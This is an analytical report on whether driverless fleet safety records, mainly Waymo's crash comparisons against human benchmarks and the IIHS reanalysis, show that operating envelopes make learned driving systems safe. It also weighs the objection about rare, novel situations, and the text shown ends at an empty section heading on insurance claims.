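# Do driverless fleet safety records show that operating envelopes work for learned systems?

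## Driverless fleets, operating envelopes and the question of rare situations

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxis are Level 4 on the driving automation scale from SAE International, a standards body. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same scale. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 4 system does all the driving in certain circumstances and needs no human ready to take over. A Level 2 system can steer and brake at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives the car in some circumstances, but the person in the driver's seat must take back control on request.

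The meaning of a safety figure depends on the level of automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, gives General Motors' SuperCruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples of Level 2. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), such systems carry their own risk because supervision is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. A crash rate for a Level 2 car therefore reflects the car and its supervisor together. Robotaxi companies can count rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the vehicle, and a crash rate over those miles comes much closer to measuring the automated system alone.

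The largest US fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. It has about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez, Reuters). The cars are concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, with only dozens in some of the newest cities. Other companies are smaller or earlier in their growth. Uber hopes to have 2,000 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) names the Chinese firms WeRide and Pony.ai as serious competitors.

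### Which parts of the software are learned

A learned system gets most of its behaviour from models fitted to data rather than from rules that engineers write and check by hand. Waymo's driving software fits that description throughout. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder", a model that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time and identifies objects fast enough for quick reactions. A second model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of scenes that require more reasoning, and Waymo says it is particularly helpful in rare and novel situations. A decoder uses both models' outputs to predict what other road users will do. *ML at Waymo*, a set of conference slides by Tsui (2026), Waymo's head of machine-learning platform, lists the car's own driving actions among the decoder's outputs.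 *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that the fast sensor module nonetheless makes Waymo's design a hybrid.

Waymo uses a separate onboard layer to check every path its main driving system proposes, according to its August 2026 blog post. The post rejects "end-to-end" design, in which one network runs from pixels to steering, because, it says, nobody can easily see how such a system reaches its decisions (Waymo, 2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, explained why in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate".

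Checking layers are an old idea in safety engineering, and the traditional case for them depends on the layers being simple. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) wrote that automated vehicles rely on machine learning for their core functions, and that engineers lack the means to prove such functions correct. They argued that a monitor that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can do without machine learning, and that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Waymo calls its own checking layer "AI-based", so the traditional argument does not obviously cover it, though the layer may well work.

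### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as places, road types, speeds, weather and hours. Engineers call it the operational design domain, or ODD. Under the SAE definition, which the standards association ASAM reproduces, an envelope can also require the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

The California Public Utilities Commission's letter *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes how California approves operating envelopes. The manufacturer specifies the envelope in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues a permit once it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company must return to the DMV before it enlarges the area. The commission separately regulates the carrying of paying passengers.

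Waymo's current envelope appears in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), and California DMV (2026) lists the envelopes of two other companies with deployment permits:

| Company | Places in California | Roads and speed | Hours | Weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Mapped areas in the north and south of the state | All road types, all speed limits | All | All rain and fog; no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
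| Nuro | San Mateo and Santa Clara counties | 25–35 mph | All | Fair, including light rain and light to moderate fog |
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in four regions, plus two interstates | 40 mph | Daytime | No flooded highways, snowstorms, or heavy smoke, dust or fog |

Waymo's row shows few restrictions. Apart from snow and ice, the main limit is the map, which keeps growing. In December 2022 the map covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025 and more of both Northern and Southern California in November 2025. The weather limits have also loosened since the 2018 permit for driverless testing, which covered fog and light rain, as Automotive Fleet reported at the time.

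One of the envelope's three purposes is to keep the cars out of conditions they cannot handle, such as icy roads. Waymo can also tighten the limits from day to day, around certain road features or in certain weather, so the envelope in force on a given day may be narrower than the one on the permit.

The operating envelope also determines where the cars can be fairly compared with human drivers. A fleet's crash rate means little without a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human-driven vehicles adjusted to match where the fleet drives and on what kinds of roads. The benchmark on Waymo's Safety Impact page uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas Waymo serves, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But this benchmark matches the permit only loosely. It leaves out freeways, which the California envelope includes, and the 271.3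 million rider-only miles on the page (to June 2026) all come from five metropolitan areas, while Waymo now serves three times that many cities.

If a Waymo car meets conditions outside its limits, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses SAE's definition of the term, a state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish the trip. Under safety guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Waymo's 2018 test cars would also stop and contact support staff when they could not interpret a situation, which was an early form of what the industry calls remote assistance.

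Engineers can build detectors for conditions that the operating envelope lists, such as snow. In other situations, a car may detect its own uncertainty and request help. Neither safeguard works if the car misreads a situation with full confidence.

### How US crash reporting works

Most of the public evidence comes from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021 and last amended in 2025. Named manufacturers and operators must report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. They have five days to do so if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user" is struck, an airbag deploys or a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or below that sum if the automated car was the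 only vehicle involved or struck something itself. A car can count as involved without touching anything if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision.

The order does not require companies to report miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the others do not, so, as IIHS points out, nobody can work out how often the other fleets crash. Human drivers fail to report about half of all their crashes and a third of those with injuries, which makes a raw comparison biased against driverless cars. Companies can also ask for confidential treatment of the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was within its operating envelope at the time, which is the item an outsider studying envelopes would most want.

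NHTSA's current order only tracks safety outcomes. The federal regulatory agenda describes a planned NHTSA rule that would include repeatable tests of driving competence and metrics to predict those outcomes as well as track them.

### The rare-novelty objection

In a hypothetical case, two movers are carrying a tall mirror across a residential street, well inside the map, on a dry afternoon. From the driverless car's position, the mirror reflects an empty lane and hides a girl wheeling her bicycle off the kerb. The street, speed, weather and hour all satisfy the permit. Movers, mirrors and bicycles are ordinary, but quite possibly nobody has ever tested the three together.

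The rare-novelty objection generalises from cases like this:

1. An envelope limits only the conditions that somebody can name in advance, such as place, speed and weather.
2. Streets that meet every one of those limits still produce combinations of people, objects and events that nobody has listed or tested.
3. Good behaviour in familiar situations does not establish how a learned system will behave in an unfamiliar one.
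4. Familiar situations fill nearly all the miles, so a system can have an excellent average and still respond badly to some particular rare event.

Therefore, neither the operating envelope nor a good average safety record shows that the system will handle the next unforeseen situation. This conclusion concerns assurance, which means justified confidence, before the outcome is known, that a system is acceptably safe. Robotaxis could still be much safer than human drivers on average.

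The first two premises are hard to dispute and the fourth is arithmetic, so the argument is mostly about the third. A defender can say that the car needs no special knowledge of mirrors if it has learned to slow down whenever a scene looks odd, and that it has already met many thousands of odd scenes. Waymo also tries to supply the missing experience through simulation. In February 2026 it announced its World Model, a generative simulator that produces realistic camera and lidar data so that the software can practise complex scenarios before it meets them on the road (Waymo, 2026). This reduces the number of untested combinations, but how much it helps depends on whether the simulator produces the ones that later occur on the road.

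A better reply may be that odd situations are common as a class, even though each one is rare. If so, a few hundred million miles of driving have included many of them, and the average already reflects the car's failures in them. This reply works only if future odd situations resemble past ones and the software that encounters them is similar enough to the software that produced the record.

Every car in a driverless fleet runs much the same software, so a single flaw can make many of them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Human drivers also meet unforeseen situations, and nobody requires new drivers to prove they can handle each one, but one driver's weakness doesn't spread to other drivers.

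### Three claims inside the title question

The statement that the safety records "show that operating envelopes work" combines three claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The first claim is that these fleets crash less often than human drivers do within the fleets' operating envelopes. Crash counts, mileage and a fair benchmark can settle this, at least for a given fleet and crash severity.

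The second claim is that the operating envelope is part of the reason for the gap between fleets and human drivers. A good benchmark comes from the same streets, so easy surroundings alone cannot explain that gap. The envelope might still contribute by keeping cars off ice, or by giving a company time to validate each new area before opening it. To test this, one would want to compare fleets with similar envelopes and different results, or one fleet before and after its limits were loosened.

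The third claim is that the record gives assurance about situations the cars have not yet met. The rare-novelty objection is directed at this claim, and a sound answer to the first claim would need further argument to apply here.

Supporters tend to rely on the first claim. Waymo says its data indicate that its cars are "already making roads safer" where they operate. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and other groups backed its latest Californian expansion, many of them citing the prospect of fewer collisions and deaths. But Waymo calls the crash record "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

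Sceptics have raised different objections. Zhao and colleagues doubted that road miles alone could ever establish very low accident rates, and wanted evidence from design and verification to count as well. San Diego's public transit agency protested against the expansion, arguing that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys. It cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission ruled that the protest raised matters outside the scope of its review.

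IIHS takes a middle position. Its president, David Harkey, accepts that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but he considers the current reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Eric Teoh, who led the institute's study, wants the system fixed so that regulators can tell whether the cars stay as safe as the fleets grow.

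## Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with human drivers

Most of the evidence that a driverless fleet crashes less often than people do on the same streets comes from Waymo itself. Waymo updates the figures on its Safety Impact page as NHTSA releases new crash reports. The latest update runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million rider-only miles:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
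| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

At these rates, average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 841 more crashes with injuries, including 55 more with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's crash counts are fairly reliable, since it must report these crashes to a regulator that can investigate it. The human rate is estimated in several steps, and most reasonable disagreement is about those steps.

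### Counting Waymo's crashes

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it files under the Standing General Order. It leaves out crashes in which its car was properly parked or nothing touched the car, because police databases don't include such vehicles either. It counts the rest regardless of fault, including crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light.

Waymo counts a crash in the any-injury group if anyone in the collision sequence reported an injury, inside or outside the Waymo car. For the airbag group, staff also review video to check whether an airbag deployed in a third vehicle. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. If Waymo cannot get the report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown".

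When Waymo launched its crash comparison page in September 2024, it left out crashes that its federal reports listed as having injuries of unknown severity. Two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted the company about the data, and Waymo (2025) credits them with prompting some of the changes it made that October. Waymo began reading the crash narratives and added four earlier crashes in which somebody had alleged an injury. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into a Waymo car's lane. The minibike's impact with the car injured nobody, but a database of human drivers' crashes would have included the event. Waymo's downloadable data lists every crash by its federal report number, so anyone can check decisions like these.

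### Why the unit is a crashed vehicle

Both rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo explains why with an example in which two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Counting crashes gives one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles, even though each driver had one crash in 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the company logs only its own mileage, so it records one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes would therefore make the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although it crashed at the same rate per mile.

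The same mistake is easy to make with national statistics, which often count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure would cut the human benchmark by over 40 percent.

### Building the human benchmark

Scanlon and colleagues, a team at Waymo, published the underlying benchmarks in 2024. They took police-reported crashes from state records and divided the number of crashed vehicles by state estimates of traffic volume. They limited the crashes and the miles to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates.

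A county average is still a poor match for a taxi service, whose cars go where riders want to go. Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore devised an adjustment that divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and weights each cell's human crash rate by Waymo's share of driving there:

*adjusted benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)*

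Suppose human drivers in a city have 8 crashed vehicles per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the city average is 3.5. If Waymo's cars do 40 percent of their driving there, they should be compared with a human rate of 4.4. In the data to July 2024, adjusting for where Waymo's cars drove raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 and the airbag benchmark from 1.45 to 1.71.

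Waymo also adjusts the injury benchmark for crashes that human drivers do not report, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the recorded number by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47 percent. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so they probably understate the human rates.

The 32 percent is a national figure, and Waymo accepts that it may not fit every city. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) noted in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* that police data from California contain far fewer damage-only crashes, relative to injury crashes, than data from Arizona or the whole country. They saw this as a strong sign that national estimates of under-reporting may not apply to individual states.

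Waymo says its method complies with the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist of recommended practices for studies of this kind. Waymo researchers helped write the checklist, but so did Eric Teoh of IIHS, and it is being developed into an international standard.

Even with a careful benchmark, some differences between robotaxis and human drivers remain. Human mileage data come as annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do more late-night driving than ordinary cars, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's relative safety. Weather may have favored Waymo in the early years. Until October 2023, its operating envelope excluded thick fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, and Kusano and colleagues describe no matching exclusion in the human data. Miles from that period are a small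 part of today's total.

Route choice is harder to judge. Waymo can keep its cars away from particular road features, such as a certain junction, but the benchmark for that cell still includes human crashes there. Avoiding such places could therefore explain some of the measured gap, which would be a real benefit of the operating envelope but not of the driving. Waymo publishes mileage by cell but not by street, so outsiders cannot tell how large this effect is.

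The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted people, and old cars. Waymo defends this by saying it wants to measure the change from existing traffic, which is how researchers have usually assessed new safety technology. In other research, it compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. But no crash rate exists for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would probably show a smaller gap in crash rates.

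### Results by city

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Injury rate, Waymo | Injury rate, benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

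Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. A city's percentage reduction therefore depends heavily on its human benchmark. San Francisco has a large effect on the total because it accounts for 30 percent of the miles but about 54 percent of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 percent instead of 82 percent.

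One possible explanation is that dense, busy streets cause more trouble for people than for Waymo's software. Another is that the injury benchmark for San Francisco is too high. The airbag figures are some reason to be cautious about that benchmark, since San Francisco's human airbag rate is only about 1.5 times that of Phoenix, while its injury rate is 3.4 times as high. Part of that difference probably comes from pedestrians and cyclists, whom a car can injure without setting off an airbag. Local differences in how people report injuries could also contribute. But Waymo's airbag crash rate is at least 77 percent lower than the human benchmark in every city, so the finding that Waymo crashes less does not depend on San Francisco.

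### Results by type of crash

The reductions are uneven across types of crash. The main groups for crashes with any injury are:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral, such as a sideswipe | 68 | 12 | −82% |
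| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes have the smallest reduction in the table, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. They are also a weak point in the airbag data, with 34 crashes against an expected 57. The differences for head-on and secondary crashes with airbag deployments are not statistically significant.

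An independent study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), suggests that other drivers cause most front-to-rear crashes involving driverless cars. It compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from all driverless operators with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. About four-fifths of the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. The method does not use mileage, so it cannot measure how often anyone crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal.

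Software has limited control over the driver behind, but a car that brakes abruptly can make rear-end crashes more likely. Jang looked for a sign of this and found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary at impact. This check is weak because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when it is hit.

Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes during turns across oncoming traffic make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This agrees with Waymo's results, because a type of crash that falls by a larger percentage than the total also becomes a smaller share of it.

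Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt, which complicates the injury figures. In Jang's data, about half of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle. Someone was injured in 44 percent of the crashes with passengers aboard and 14 percent of those without. Jang attributes about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes to occupancy. That gap concerns injuries per crash, so the percentage cannot be applied directly to Waymo's injuries per mile.

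Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This is a good answer, because Waymo had 82 percent fewer airbag crashes than expected of human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes. The airbag figure is probably the best single number on the page, since it also needs no correction for unreported crashes and is based on enough events (about 80 for Waymo against some 437 expected) to be statistically firm.

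### How much chance and the benchmark matter

Crash counts vary by chance even if the underlying risk stays fixed, and the variation matters most when the count is small. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 94.82 percent reduction. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 observed, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Waymo models crashes with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If a fleet has *n* crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying number runs from the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with shape *n* to the 97.5th percentile of one with shape *n* + 1. For three crashes, those limits are 0.62 and 8.77, or about 1 and 15 percent of the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, so the reduction lies between roughly 85 and 99 percent. Random variation in the human figure hardly changes the result,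 because people drive billions of miles in these cities. If three other crashes with missing police reports proved to be serious, the estimated reduction would still be about 90 percent.

Injury crashes are common enough that chance matters much less. Waymo had about 183, compared with 1,024 expected, and the same calculation gives a reduction of between 79 and 85 percent. This interval accounts only for chance, and Waymo has no straightforward way to calculate one for the under-reporting estimate.

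Without that correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74 percent lower instead of 82 percent. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it leaves out unreported human injuries but counts every injury alleged after a Waymo crash. Removing the reweighting as well would still leave Waymo's rate about two-thirds below the benchmark, assuming the reweighting raises the benchmark by the same 29 percent as in 2024.

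The under-reporting correction matters more when Waymo uses crash rates to estimate how many people it has spared injury. Waymo (2026) presents the 841 avoided crashes as a count of those people, assuming at least one injured person per crash. The correction adds about 330 of the expected crashes behind that figure. Without them, the number avoided would be a little over 500.

### From one million miles to 271 million

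*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) was Waymo's first published analysis of this kind. It covered one million miles and found very few events, with no reported injuries and two collisions comparable to those in a national database of police-reported, tow-away crashes. Waymo (2023) already argued that a fair comparison should include only events that human drivers would typically report, and should account for road type, weather and traffic.

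The first peer-reviewed comparison with local human benchmarks covered 7.14 million miles to October 2023, three-quarters of them in Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 2.80, a reduction of 80 percent. The rate was based on four crashes, and the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 44 to 96 percent. The paper's first version gave a rate of 0.41, corresponding to three crashes, and Waymo (2023) announced an 85 percent reduction on that basis. At that mileage, one more crash lowered the estimated reduction by five percentage points.

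The paper's results for minor crashes depend heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of crashes with any damage or injury was 57 percent higher than a human benchmark of 10.5 per million miles, based on police records corrected for under-reporting. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Waymo's rate was 70 percent lower than a second human benchmark of 64.9 per million miles, based on cameras and sensors in cars mostly used for ride-hailing. Neither benchmark matched Waymo's reporting rules well, and about half of Waymo's crashes in traffic changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph.

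Cummings (2024) reached the opposite conclusion to Waymo's. It compared all of Waymo's federally reported crashes in California with a national rate of police-reported crashes, which made Waymo appear four times worse than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues replied that Waymo's count included light scrapes that no human driver would report, and that Cummings had combined driverless miles with miles that had a human test driver. Their reply is convincing, but it does not establish that Waymo has fewer minor crashes, and they called their own results on that point inconclusive.

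Waymo has since stopped making the comparison for minor crashes. NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025 so that companies must report some kinds of light contact but not others, and no human benchmark covers the same set of crashes. Waymo also moved its police-reported results from the web page to the download, because California's records miss so many damage-only crashes. Both decisions have good technical reasons, but the outcomes still shown on the page are the more favourable ones. At 7.14 million miles, the reduction was 55 percent for police-reported crashes and 80 percent for injuries. IIHS researchers have since put the reduction in police-reportable crashes at 68 percent.

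The second peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), extended the record to 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Intersection crashes already showed the largest reduction. The paper also covered serious injuries, which had been too rare to analyse at 7.14 million miles.

Waymo's reported crash reductions have changed little as its mileage has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, 83 percent fewer than the 78 expected of human drivers. At 170 million miles, Waymo again reported an 83 percent reduction in airbag crashes, along with reductions of 82 percent for injuries and 92 percent for serious injuries. Waymo (2026) reported a 94 percent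 reduction in serious injuries after 220 million miles. These are running totals over many software versions, so each update shares most of its data with the one before.

### What Waymo does not claim

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. It counts deaths in the category for serious injury or worse, but that category contains only about three crashes and cannot support a claim about deaths alone. Waymo also cites a simulation study of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The study reconstructed crashes that human drivers caused, so it would not reveal a new kind of fatal error by the software.

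Waymo has also driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. Higher speeds could change the number and severity of crashes, so the reductions seen on surface streets may not hold on freeways.

Waymo says that a lower crash rate does not make its system "safe enough", and it uses its safety case to judge whether the system is. Kusano and colleagues explain that the company must make this decision before deployment, so a study of past crashes cannot support it. They add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself show an absence of unreasonable risk.

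However, Waymo uses the record to answer doubts about unusual situations, arguing that such events are common across a whole fleet. Its examples are a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. The argument works well for hazards like these, which recur often enough for failures to show up in the crash rate.

The comparison is less informative about situations the fleet has never encountered. Waymo classifies crashes by which road users collided and from what direction, so its tables do not separate familiar hazards from unfamiliar ones. Ten more injury crashes, each in a situation nobody had foreseen, would have lowered the reduction in injury crashes only from 82 percent to 81 percent.

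## Independent and insurance-based comparisons

Waymo chose the methods for its own crash comparison, so it matters whether people using other methods get similar results. IIHS judged each reported crash separately, the reinsurer Swiss Re analyzed insurance claims with Waymo, and an independent researcher compared types of crash without using mileage. All three still relied on some data that Waymo supplied.

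### How IIHS decided which crashes to count

The IIHS figure of 68 percent fewer crashes comes from a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines* (2026). They began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and a manufacturer and its contractor may both file, so the reports covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the incident happened on private property, or there was no real crash, as when a parking gate came down on a car. They excluded two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

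The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They aimed to ignore the costly sensors and the company name on the car. An airbag deployment always qualified, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups as reportable, or 22 percent of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

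Instead of adding unreported crashes to the human side, as Waymo does, Teoh and colleagues removed from Waymo's side the crashes that people would not have reported, so a mistake in Waymo's estimate cannot affect their result. For the human side they used police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, without freeways:

| Urban area | Waymo driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
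| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because it rests on two Waymo crashes, against 1.9 expected from human drivers over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have been 48 percent below the human rate. The overall reduction of 68 percent is much more certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. It pools human miles from cities where Waymo drove different amounts, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there only changes the reduction to 67 percent, or 64 Waymo crashes against about 192 expected from human drivers.

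The weak point is the judgement about police reports, which the researchers accept is subjective. They checked it against a federal data field and found police involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of those they left out. They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. But the 16 percent amounts to about 92 of the 577 excluded crashes, which suggests they counted too few.

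The researchers left out 308 of Waymo's driverless crashes. If police were involved in 16 percent of those too, adding them back would raise Waymo's count from 64 to about 113, still 41 percent below the human figure. This adjustment is harsh on Waymo, since police may come to a minor scrape because a car with no driver is blocking the lane. The gap would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 128 of the 308 crashes.

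The counts are small when the crashes are divided by type. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91 percent below the human rate. Other vehicles rear-ended them 13 times, 40 percent below the human rate, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, 19 percent above the human rate, with a confidence interval from 62 percent below that rate to almost four times it. Three crashes are too few to confirm or contradict the 86 percent reduction in cyclist injury crashes reported on Waymo's page.

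### San Francisco: 35 percent or 90 percent?

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports on its web page 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. Most of the difference arises because the IIHS figure covers all police-reportable crashes, including those without injuries. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a Waymo rate in San Francisco of 0.31 per million miles, compared with 1.27 for human drivers. That is a 76 percent reduction, though it is based on only five Waymo crashes.

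The 35 percent reduction is probably too low an estimate for all crashes. According to Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), it may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The IIHS data give this some support. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of the human crashes that police recorded in San Francisco, but only 29 percent in Phoenix. San Francisco's crashes could be more harmful, but more likely its police record fewer minor ones. Each missing human crash makes Waymo look worse by comparison, because the researchers applied one standard to Waymo's crashes everywhere. The estimate is also imprecise, because 25 crashes are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4 to 58 percent.

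The remaining difference, between 76 and 90 percent, comes mainly from the human benchmark. The IIHS injury rate of 1.27 covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not yet drive. Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 gives most weight to the streets its cars use and includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Adding the same estimate to the IIHS rate would raise it only to about 1.87. Much of the rest must come from geography and from differences in how the two teams handled the records. The IIHS data also end earlier, in 2024, while Waymo's run to June 2026.

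A third human crash rate comes from *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper uses Uber's reports to the state on its human drivers in San Francisco in 2020. The drivers covered 139 million miles and had 518 crashes with an alleged injury, or 3.7 per million miles. This rate may be somewhat too high, because the mileage includes only trips that began and ended in the city, while the crashes include any that happened there.

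Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 looks quite different against each of these figures:

| Human figure for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate of 0.67 by comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS, police-reported | 1.27 | −47% |
| IIHS, plus Waymo's estimate of unreported crashes | 1.87 | −64% |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 3.7 | −82% |
| Waymo's benchmark | 6.71 | −90% |

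Waymo does much better than human drivers even against the IIHS police-reported figure, which leaves out injuries in human-driven crashes that were not reported to police. But a 90 percent reduction is the top of the range, and a better estimate for San Francisco is a reduction of at least half, and probably more than two-thirds.

### Insurance claims

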